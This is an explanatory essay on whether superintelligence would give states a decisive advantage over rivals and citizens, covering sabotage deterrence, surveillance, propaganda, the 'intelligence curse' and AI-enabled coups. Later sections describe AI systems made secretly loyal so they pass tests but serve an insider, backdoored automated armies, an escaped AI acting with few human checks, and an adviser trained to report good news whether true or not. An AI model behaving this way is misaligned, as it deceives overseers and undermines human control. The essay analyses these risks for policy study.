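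Such knowledge could be very useful to a spy agency. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Any state with a practical way to break the encryption could read its rivals' stored messages, even if those rivals had since changed their encryption. There is no public evidence that the United States has used the new findings in this way.

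The advantage was limited, partly because American banks, companies and agencies also rely on public cryptography, so secrecy would have left the United States exposed along with its rivals. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA called for an immediate upgrade on 2 December and that eight large technology companies backed it. China and Russia could read the warning too, so it also helped them. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, already offered a remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

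The discovery was also hard to monopolise. Two companies made it independently, and they pointed out that labs outside the United States also do such research. The government depended on private firms to report the discovery, which is one of the weaknesses of merely permitting AI development.

A superintelligence might find hundreds of such weaknesses at once, including some with no ready fix, and its owner might exploit them before anyone noticed. The December case therefore doesn't rule out a decisive advantage, but it does show that a state with an important secret can still do best by warning everyone.

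### What would shrink the prize

Espionage could quickly erase a lead. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copies them gets the results of years of research in one file. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but not the time and talent that went into creating it. Aschenbrenner worried about this and wanted American laboratories to have much stronger security. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

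Rivals can also copy a model without stealing it. In distillation, developers train their own model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it many of the same abilities at much lower cost. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls, which would hold back its competitors, so its account is not neutral. A government could prevent distillation by keeping its best system secret, but would then lose most of the income and economic growth that come from letting people use it.

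Slow production also limits what the leader can do, even if nobody copies its work. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, any single invention stays out of the rival's reach for only six months, but a new submarine or missile normally takes years to design, build and test. Fearon adds that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm still requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. AI could speed up much of this work, especially if robots did the building. Software is the main exception because it needs no factory, so a short lead would probably matter most in cyberattacks.

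In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects the economic benefits of advanced AI to build up over years, while accidents and misuse reduce them. A country that developed it second but managed these incidents better could therefore overtake the first. This argument works well if countries are competing for prosperity, but less well if the first country can use its lead to stop the second from catching up.

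Rivals will respond before any of this happens. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not claim that anyone had used them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). A month earlier, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese officials privately feared Mythos because they had no access to it. Both models fall well short of superintelligence, but a government worried about them already has reason to spend more on its own AI, spy harder and protect its nuclear forces, all of which would reduce the value of an American lead.

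In formal models of racing, the size of the prize is a variable called the winner's advantage. Theft, imitation and delay would all reduce it, though not necessarily to zero. They would matter least if AI progress were extremely fast, because a stolen model soon goes out of date when the original improves every week.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that could neither catch up nor steal the technology might attack the project instead. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

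Suppose the United States seems close to superintelligence. Both likely outcomes are bad for China. If the Americans lose control of the system, it endangers everyone, and if they keep control, they can dominate China. So China has good reason to sabotage the project. It might begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil the training of new models, and finally bomb data centres. The United States can foresee this, so it has less reason to pursue superintelligence. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed.

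Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. If MAIM worked, no state could win a strategic monopoly, and trying for one would only provoke sabotage.

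Critics have questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed changes that the theory would need. One difficulty is that a training run for a superintelligence may look much like one for a better chatbot, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A state may therefore attack an ordinary business if it strikes early, or act too late if it waits for proof. Sabotage might also delay a rival by only a few weeks, after which the rival would hide its work better and have a new grievance.

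Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests that states first agree on safety and security standards and threaten force only over extreme violations. This would partly help states decide what should trigger an attack, because they would be responding to a breach they had all defined beforehand instead of guessing what a rival was building.

Nuclear weapons create a further problem for MAIM. Fearon argues that they would protect the leader's data centres as well as a state that lost the race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They think the danger would be greater if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very quickly. In that case a government might risk nuclear war,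 as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

### Preventive attack

Analysts at RAND have studied how to stop preventive attacks, which a state launches to weaken a rival before the rival becomes too strong. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of the same collection as Fearon's, says that an AI race will lead to war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and they then decide that using it is worthwhile. Leaders have had such a motive before. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but never did.

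Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its AI industry with defences, secrecy and spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. It can threaten to retaliate, although this works poorly against sabotage or assassination if nobody can prove who was responsible. It can also reassure its rivals, for example by sharing technology, so that they have less to fear from being behind. He adds that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and try to put them to better use.

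*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) turns some of these ideas into advice for the United States. It recommends making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries produce. The strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. It fits poorly with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. If resilience made sabotage useless, states would have less reason to attempt it, but they would also be less deterred from racing.

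### If the prize is not real

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than AI's capabilities. A government that believes in a decisive strategic advantage could therefore race for it even if Fearon is right that none exists.

The government would probably still gain better medicine, faster growth and stronger cyber defences, and it might find weaknesses in its own codes before its enemies did. But it could get much of this from AI short of superintelligence, or by following a little behind the leader. It would also have some protection if the prize turned out to be real, which matters to a government that can't tell in advance whether Fearon is right.

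The state might also gain bargaining power if its rivals shared its mistake and made concessions, but relying on this is dangerous. Brundage warns that a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel that it must strike first, and it would feel this even if its deterrent were perfectly safe. Racing would also risk losing control of the AI, whether or not the military advantage is real.

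Missile defence is a small-scale precedent. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and built defences that could not have stopped a large Russian attack. Russia still worried about them, and according to Fearon, this seems to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean underwater, where missile defences could not intercept it.

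## What could it give rulers over their own citizens?

Fearon's main objection to the idea of a decisive advantage over rivals is that some of them have nuclear weapons. Citizens have none, so the objection doesn't apply to a government's power over them. A ruler who gave up hope of dominating other nuclear powers might still want superintelligence to use at home. The ruler could use it to learn what people are doing and planning, change what they believe, and raise revenue without relying on their work. Governments already use weaker AI for surveillance and persuasion, so there is some evidence about both. The gain in revenue is still a forecast, based largely on a comparison with oil states.

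### Knowing what people do and plan

Surveillance used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and even more informers to watch a population of around 16 million. Somebody had to listen to each recorded call and read each opened letter, so the Stasi had to choose whom to watch closely. AI can now do much of that work. A program can search the video from thousands of cameras for one face, and a language model can read a whole city's messages and pick out the few that mention a protest.

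China has probably gone furthest in this direction. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. They found that Chinese authorities use AI in policing, courts and prisons, and that Beijing wants AI to recommend judgments and sentences in court. The state also pays for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which companies have little reason to build themselves because the markets are small. The stated purpose is to monitor what people say in those languages.

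Russia's Oculus system scans online text for forbidden content and monitors the people who share it, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026). The same paper describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users had ChatGPT debug a social media monitoring tool and draft promotional material for it. The material explained how the tool's findings could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. The users' exact connection to the Chinese state is uncertain.

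### What Chinese police bought after protests

A government may buy surveillance AI that doesn't work. The best evidence that it works comes from a study of China, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether unrest leads the police to buy face recognition and whether the technology then reduces unrest.

They took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. It listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 companies that make face recognition systems, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

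The economists compared prefectures, the districts that make up Chinese provinces, from quarter to quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), its security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

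Some other change, such as an economic slump, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the economists used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a protest also happens locally, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy. Counting only the unrest they could predict from these conditions, the economists estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38. This higher figure is uncertain because their procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different divisions was 0.24.

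Testing whether face recognition reduces unrest was harder, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. The economists instead measured how strongly unrest responded to weather that favoured it. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. Face recognition together with high-resolution cameras weakened the weather's effect by at least half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

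AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce protests. This suggests that police use of the technology mattered, and that the pattern was not just a result of well-run or modern local governments having both more AI and fewer protests. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

The companies benefited too. Two years after a company won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other. A government that buys AI only to control protests may therefore speed up AI development in general, which is one way the drift could happen.

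The study has several limits. The economists inferred political motives from the timing of contracts, because none of the contracts is explicitly for stopping protests. Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, one of the most heavily surveilled regions. The estimate of how far AI reduces unrest is also fairly imprecise. In the simplest analysis it is significant only at the 10% level, though it is significant at the 5% level once the economists allow for differences in population. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Reducing the effect of weather that favors protests by a quarter would help the police, but it is far from total control.

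### Shaping what people believe

A government can influence what chatbots tell people by regulating the companies that build them. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI, and that its rules extend its existing internet censorship.

Under the national standard that Ryan and colleagues describe, developers must exclude any source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal or undesirable". They must check at least 4,000 items by hand from each collection of data, and at least 96% must pass. They must also test the finished model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 categories of risk. Large technology companies such as Tencent and Baidu sell AI censorship tools to smaller firms, which makes obeying the rules cheaper. However, more than 100 job advertisements for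 censors showed that companies still rely on human reviewers for cultural and political judgement.

A government can also influence chatbots it does not regulate, because they learn from text on the web. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. They also compared countries and found that where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in that country's language. They trace this influence to the models' training data. Members of the team later found that newer models had memorised more phrases from state-coordinated media than the models in the original study.

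AI systems have plenty of state media to learn from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examines which outlets they cite. When people in 16 countries asked questions in their national language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. State media received 16.7% of the citations to a country's own outlets when questions were in the national language, but 6.0% when they were in English. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English.

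These figures do not necessarily mean that AI systems favour state media. State outlets received about as many citations as expected from their share of readers (1.01 times), while the commercial outlets received far fewer (0.61 times). This may be because commercial publishers often charge for articles or block AI companies from collecting them, while governments give their propaganda away.

None of these numbers measures how many people changed their minds. Most of the articles were written for human readers, so much of their influence on chatbots was probably unplanned. Now that the effect is public knowledge, governments have a stronger reason to seek it, an incentive Waight and colleagues warn about.

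### Money without taxpayers

Even a dictator usually needs citizens who work and pay tax. A sick or badly educated population produces less, and taxpayers tend to ask what they get for their money. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on income that doesn't come from its people's work, usually from oil sold abroad. Such a government can keep taxes low and spend freely on public services and on favours for possible opponents, so it faces fewer demands to share power.

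*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews the evidence for this theory. An analysis of 29 studies found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. According to Ross, no country with high oil and gas income had made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. In an experiment in Blora, an Indonesian district, people monitored officials more after a treatment about taxation, but not after one about windfall revenue. Oil's clearest effect is to keep existing autocracies in power, while its effect on existing democracies is much less certain.

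Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this theory to AI in 2025 and called the result the "intelligence curse". In their account, companies replace workers with AI that does their jobs better and more cheaply. Governments then collect most of their money from AI developers and businesses that use AI. Schools, hospitals and unemployment benefits bring in little or no extra revenue, so rulers lose their financial reason to pay for them. Workers also can't pressure rulers by striking, since nobody needs their labour.

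Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If rich countries came to depend on AI companies about as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that would be a sign that the curse had begun. Drago and Laine expect it to be worse than the oil version, because oil eventually runs out and people still have to pump and ship it. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores a similar danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), but presents it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very serious consequences.

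Critics dispute whether oil has this effect. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no evidence that it does. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and agreed about the period before the late 1970s. After 1980, however, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking over their oil industries in the 1970s, because foreign companies had kept most of the profits until then. Some other political scientists still attribute the whole pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

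If Andersen and Ross are right, AI would free rulers from depending on taxpayers only if the state captured a large share of the profits. A government that let private companies keep the money would be more like an oil state of the 1950s, when oil companies kept much of the profit. Rulers would therefore have a financial motive to direct or own AI development rather than just permit it, or at least to tax it heavily.

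Oil wealth also affects countries very differently. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has saved more than $1.7 trillion for its people. Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but a reader commenting on *The intelligence curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways. Drago and Laine also compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a closer match that they take from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both were poor autocracies in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person. Oman built public services and cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed extremely poor.

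Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people in an AI economy, because the state could spot nearly every serious threat in advance and use drones against an uprising. If so, the three gains would reinforce each other. With AI revenue, a ruler would no longer need taxpayers, and surveillance and drones would remove the fear of revolt that leads some oil states to share their wealth.

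AI may also be a poor substitute for oil revenue, because a model, unlike a barrel of oil, loses much of its value as soon as a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. Competition could leave AI developers with small profits and the state with little to tax, though the owners of chips, land and power stations might still do well. The same reader also objected that the forecast seems to require AI that can do every job but somehow isn't dangerous. A ruler who wanted to live on AI revenue would therefore have to solve the control problem first, or accept the risk.

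### Elected governments

Democratic leaders have some of the same motives, and their police buy some of the same technology. Britain's Home Office announced ten more vans for live facial recognition in August 2025, although a court had ruled in 2020 that one Welsh police force was using the technology unlawfully. In the United States, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Courts, journalists and opposition parties can limit such uses only if they find out about them.

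Elected governments also try to influence what AI systems tell people. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) cites the Trump administration pressing technology companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. It lists Vietnam, Russia and Iran among the countries that have tried to make models conform to their governments' politics. The paper warns that the methods that make a model follow its developer's values would work just as well for a censor. American companies can refuse their government's requests more safely than Chinese companies can, although many American companies want government contracts.

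Revenue from AI could also tempt elected leaders. Ross describes five studies of local politics in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, all of which found that windfalls of oil money or similar income helped elected officials stay in office longer. A president or prime minister with no wish to become a dictator could likewise use AI revenue to cut taxes before an election.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* that any system able to defeat foreign armies would also be stronger than every institution at home. The few people who controlled it could ignore Congress and the courts, even if they had built it to defend democracy. This conclusion could hold even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, because an AI could overpower American courts without being able to find Russian submarines.

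Few elected officials would openly support superintelligence as a way to gain power over citizens. Some might support it because they feared that political opponents or a private company would control it first. But elections also give them a reason for restraint, since a party that expects to lose power some day would be building a tool that its opponents would inherit.

### What superintelligence would add

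Today's surveillance systems can find a known face or a forbidden phrase, but they are bad at detecting intentions that people hide. A superintelligence might combine someone's purchases, movements and friendships and work out that they would join a revolt, perhaps before they had decided to. It could then talk to each citizen for years, learning which arguments persuaded that person and which made them suspicious. Nobody knows how well the prediction or the persuasion would work. Some revolts start with a chance event that no amount of data would predict, and people who know that the state is using a machine to persuade them may stop listening to it.

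Superintelligence would add less to a ruler's revenue. Even without it, AGI could do most desk work and, with good enough robots, much physical work. A superintelligence might make the country far richer, but a ruler would not need that extra wealth to stop depending on taxpayers.

The strongest domestic reason to go beyond AGI is probably competition from citizens. If dissidents had AI as good as the government's, they could use it to hide their plans, expose propaganda and organise. A ruler could respond by building better AI, but banning or restricting what citizens use would be cheaper and much less dangerous.

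Controlling its own citizens also gives a government little reason to build superintelligence first. Chinese police did not need the world's most capable AI to reduce the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by a quarter. A ruler who worried mainly about unrest could wait for another country to build superintelligence, see whether it stayed under control, and then buy or copy it. Waiting would make sense only if the ruler did not also fear the other country.

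A superintelligence good enough at surveillance and persuasion to control a population would also be dangerous to the ruler who owned it. It would have as much information about the ruler's habits and weaknesses as about anyone else's. If most reports about the country came through the system, the ruler might have no independent way to check them and would be easy to mislead. The company that built the system might also be able to mislead the ruler by secretly changing its instructions. A cautious autocrat might therefore prefer several weaker systems that check one another, the way many autocrats already keep rival security services.

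## Would centralised control reduce resistance?

Centralised control, in which a single authority commands the most capable AI or the project that builds it, might reduce resistance in two ways. First, AI that reliably carried out orders might let a ruler manage without most armed subordinates. Autocrats need these subordinates but cannot fully trust them, which is why they keep rival security services. Second, a single government project might face less opposition from companies, staff and the public than work spread across many private firms. The first argument is stronger, since obedient AI probably would reduce refusals, although it would also create new dangers for the ruler.

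### Why rulers need other people

Rulers need other people to make arrests and collect taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus. It attributes universal public education and broad political participation partly to the state's dependence on its citizens.

Selectorate theory is an attempt to specify whom a ruler depends on. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen generals in a military dictatorship. A leader can keep a few dozen generals happy with mansions and import licences. Buying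 off millions of voters this way would cost too much, so an elected leader does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and clean water.

The theory also explains why members of a small coalition stay loyal. Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and could draw them from a selectorate of one million. If a challenger would pick a new coalition at random, a supporter who helps the challenger to power has only about a one in 1,000 chance of a place in it. Most supporters will therefore tolerate a lot before they desert.

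If machines did the work of the police and army, the coalition a ruler depends on might shrink to the few people who maintained the machines. The ruler could then neglect almost everyone else. Drago and Laine expect the same neglect if AI revenue replaces taxes.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the theory's main concepts fit autocracies that have no working institutions for replacing leaders. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, object that the statistical technique behind the supporting evidence suffers from omitted variable bias, so effects attributed to the size of the coalition may have another cause. These criticisms cast doubt on the theory's predictions about policy, but rulers clearly do need helpers, and helpers have sometimes refused to cooperate.

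### A refusal in Moscow

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that they had taken over. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly every armed person in the country. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow.

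Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building, where tens of thousands of people gathered to protect him. The plotters prepared to storm the building on the night of 20 August, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite commando unit, refused to take part. Several army and air force commanders also held back. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day and the coup collapsed.

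Much of this account comes from officers who had good reason to say afterwards that they had refused. The plotters also hesitated and may never have given a final order to attack. Still, they evidently doubted that their own forces would obey, and that doubt was enough to stop them.

Armed drones would have fired into a crowd if ordered to, but whether they would have saved the 1991 Soviet coup depends on whose orders they followed. If they obeyed the defence minister, the plotters would probably have won. If they obeyed only the lawful president, the coup would have failed on the first morning, because the plotters were holding him prisoner in Crimea. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) want a superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A ruler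 who hoped to escape resistance would want the operators' instructions to come first, and might be the one deciding how to build the system.

### How much the number of people matters

Suppose an order succeeds only if everyone in a chain carries it out, and each person has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power of the number of people, which is about 60% for 10 people and 0.6% for 100. If machines that never refuse replaced all but three of the people, the chance would rise to 86%.

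Real people do not decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana and the Soviet coup of 1991, argues that soldiers mostly try to end up on the winning side of a coup, so each watches what the others do. One public refusal can lead a whole regiment to refuse, and a broadcast that makes the plotters look sure to win can lead it to join them.

Suppose, for example, that on nine occasions out of ten everyone considers the order acceptable and obeys. On the tenth, the order looks outrageous or likely to fail, and each person has a 50% chance of refusing. The average probability of refusal is still 5%, but the results are very different.

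| People who must obey | Chance that nobody refuses, if they decide independently | Chance that nobody refuses, if refusals are linked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 91% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |

When refusals are linked, cutting the chain from 100 people to three hardly helps the ruler. A large organisation will usually obey, but when it doesn't, about half its members refuse at once. A mutiny threatens the ruler much more than a lone objector, whom someone else can replace. Machines would be most valuable during a mutiny, because neither a crowd nor news that another unit had changed sides would deter them.

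Drones might all fail together, though, because thousands of them could run copies of the same model. A fault or hidden instruction in one would probably be in all of them. If each copy had a 5% chance of disobeying, the whole army might disobey together 5% of the time and obey completely otherwise.

### Coups with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how machines could replace human helpers. It argues that a very small group, perhaps one person, could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy, because the group would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

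Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could become possible. A head of state could have military and government AI built to obey them personally, whatever the law required. Someone at an AI developer could make a system secretly loyal to them, so that it behaved normally in tests but served them when it mattered. If that system helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group with far better AI than anyone else could use it to plan the coup, break into computer networks and design weapons.

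The proposed remedies are to build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, to have independent experts check those systems for secret loyalties, and to give several institutions access to the most capable models.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to existing dictatorships. Today, supporters can abandon or overthrow a dictator who disappoints them, but they could not if aligned AI carried out the key functions of the state.

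This is a forecast, since nobody has yet staged such a coup. It also depends on governments handing much of their work, including military work, to AI. As long as people drive the tanks and guard the ministries, a coup can't be carried out without them, however well an AI plans it. A state could automate its tax office and courts long before its infantry, so soldiers might keep the power to refuse orders longest, and their refusal has often mattered most.

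### Successors

The economist Bryan Caplan gives a reason to doubt that a regime most needs obedient subordinates. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he observes that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. It became milder after they died because successors such as Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth on the same scale. He thinks the Soviet Union collapsed largely because a reformer, Gorbachev, became leader, which the ruling Politburo could have prevented by considering only hard-liners.

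Caplan therefore expects better surveillance of the public to make little difference. In his view, the real danger to a totalitarian regime is a secret sceptic inside the party who rises to lead it. He suggests that brain scans or genetic screening might one day keep such people out, and that life extension could remove the problem by keeping the same leader in power. Contact with freer and richer countries makes officials lose faith in the system, but a regime that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals. A world government would not face this choice because it would have no rivals.

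Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. The figure falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one remains. He admits that these numbers involve much guesswork, and he has few cases to learn from. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically a single observation.

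The chapter barely mentions AI. In a footnote, Caplan doubts that any country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the others. But AI might solve the problem of succession. A ruler could leave instructions for machines with fixed goals to keep enforcing after his death, whereas human successors can lose faith in the goals they inherit, as Khrushchev and Deng did. The ruler would have to be very sure of his instructions, because he could not correct them later and might have left nobody else with the power to do so.

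### New dangers for the ruler

A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would have fewer soldiers to worry about, but would have to worry more about whoever sets the machines' instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to seize control of an automated army, including political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyberattacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that a single corrupt official or a sophisticated hack could be enough to turn a democracy into an autocracy. The same methods would also work against a ruler who is already an autocrat.

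Selectorate theory suggests that these insiders would be unusually hard to control. Suppose only four engineers fully understand the system and the ruler needs three of them. An engineer who helps a challenger then has about a 75% chance of being needed by the new ruler, compared with 0.1% for the deserter in the earlier example. These engineers could ask for almost anything, or change sides at little risk. The ruler could train more of them, but each new engineer could also tamper with the machines.

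A single command point would also be easier to seize. In 1991 the plotters controlled the ministries and still couldn't count on the troops. If one control room could direct the whole army, a group that captured it wouldn't need to persuade anyone else. The obvious protection is to require several officials to approve each important order, as the United States does with two-person rules for handling nuclear weapons. But this brings back people who can refuse, so the ruler has to weigh the risk of refusal against the risk of seizure. If three officials each independently refused 5% of orders, about one order in seven would fail.

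Resistance can also be useful to a ruler, because people who object to an order sometimes know that it will end badly. Caplan notes that Hitler's generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy. Hitler overruled them, the army obeyed, and the regime was destroyed within 13 years of taking power. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Caplan argues that officials in totalitarian states keep quiet about looming disasters because reporting them comes dangerously close to disloyalty.

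An AI adviser might be more honest than a human one because it can't be threatened with prison, but that would depend on its training. If a ruler rewarded good news, the system would probably learn to report it whether or not it was true.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. People obey partly because the state can imprison them, but it cannot imprison an AI agent or frighten it with the threat of prison. The paper concludes that "machine loyalty" will not be loyalty in human terms. It adds that AI will make many workers redundant, leaving the regime with more discontented citizens.

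This argument is strongest if alignment fails. A developer that still has control can retrain or delete a system that disobeys, and a well-aligned system would obey without threats. But no ruler today could be confident that alignment would hold in an autonomous army, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

The same lack of resistance would help an AI that escaped control. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who tried to seize power with AI would have to trust it to do the work, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. An AI that needed 100 officials to carry out its plans would face the same odds as a human plotter, and some of the officials might notice something was wrong. If it needed three, or none, it could act before anyone found out.

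### Who would oppose a single project?

A government that wanted to build superintelligence would need cooperation from companies, researchers and the public. If it merged the leading companies' work into one state-run project to overcome their objections, much of the opposition would come earlier, as companies fought over money, ownership and control before the project began.

Opposition from staff can make a company drop a government project. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir. When several companies can do the same job, a refusal by one of them may do little to hinder the government.

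When several companies could each build a system, the government needs only one to agree, whereas in the chain everyone had to obey. If there were four such companies and each had a 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time, assuming that they decided independently. If the government had instead put all the researchers into a single project, a few indispensable people could halt everything by refusing. On this measure, a government that wants to overcome resistance should prefer several projects.

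A single secret project does have other ways to contain dissent. Joseph Rotblat is often described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. In July 1945, about 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a clear chance to surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Truman never saw it. Google's employees could talk to newspapers and find similar jobs elsewhere, but the Manhattan Project's staff worked under wartime secrecy and had no rival project to join.

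Centralised control could reduce or increase public opposition. Voters would not object to a secret project they did not know about. But if they found out, they would have one government to hold responsible, whereas blame is harder to assign when many companies share the work and each can blame its competitors.

### Secrecy and oversight

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, is the most detailed comparison of one project with several. They are very unsure whether centralising is better but lean against it, mainly because it would concentrate power.

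Competing developers have the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's misconduct. They may also compete to look more responsible, for instance by publishing safety research. To win customers, they have to sell good AI to the rest of the world, which keeps everyone else from falling too far behind. A single project would remove all three pressures, and it would probably have much closer ties to the White House than any one company has now. Hadshar and Davidson think this would make a coup easier, partly because fewer outsiders could detect a secret loyalty.

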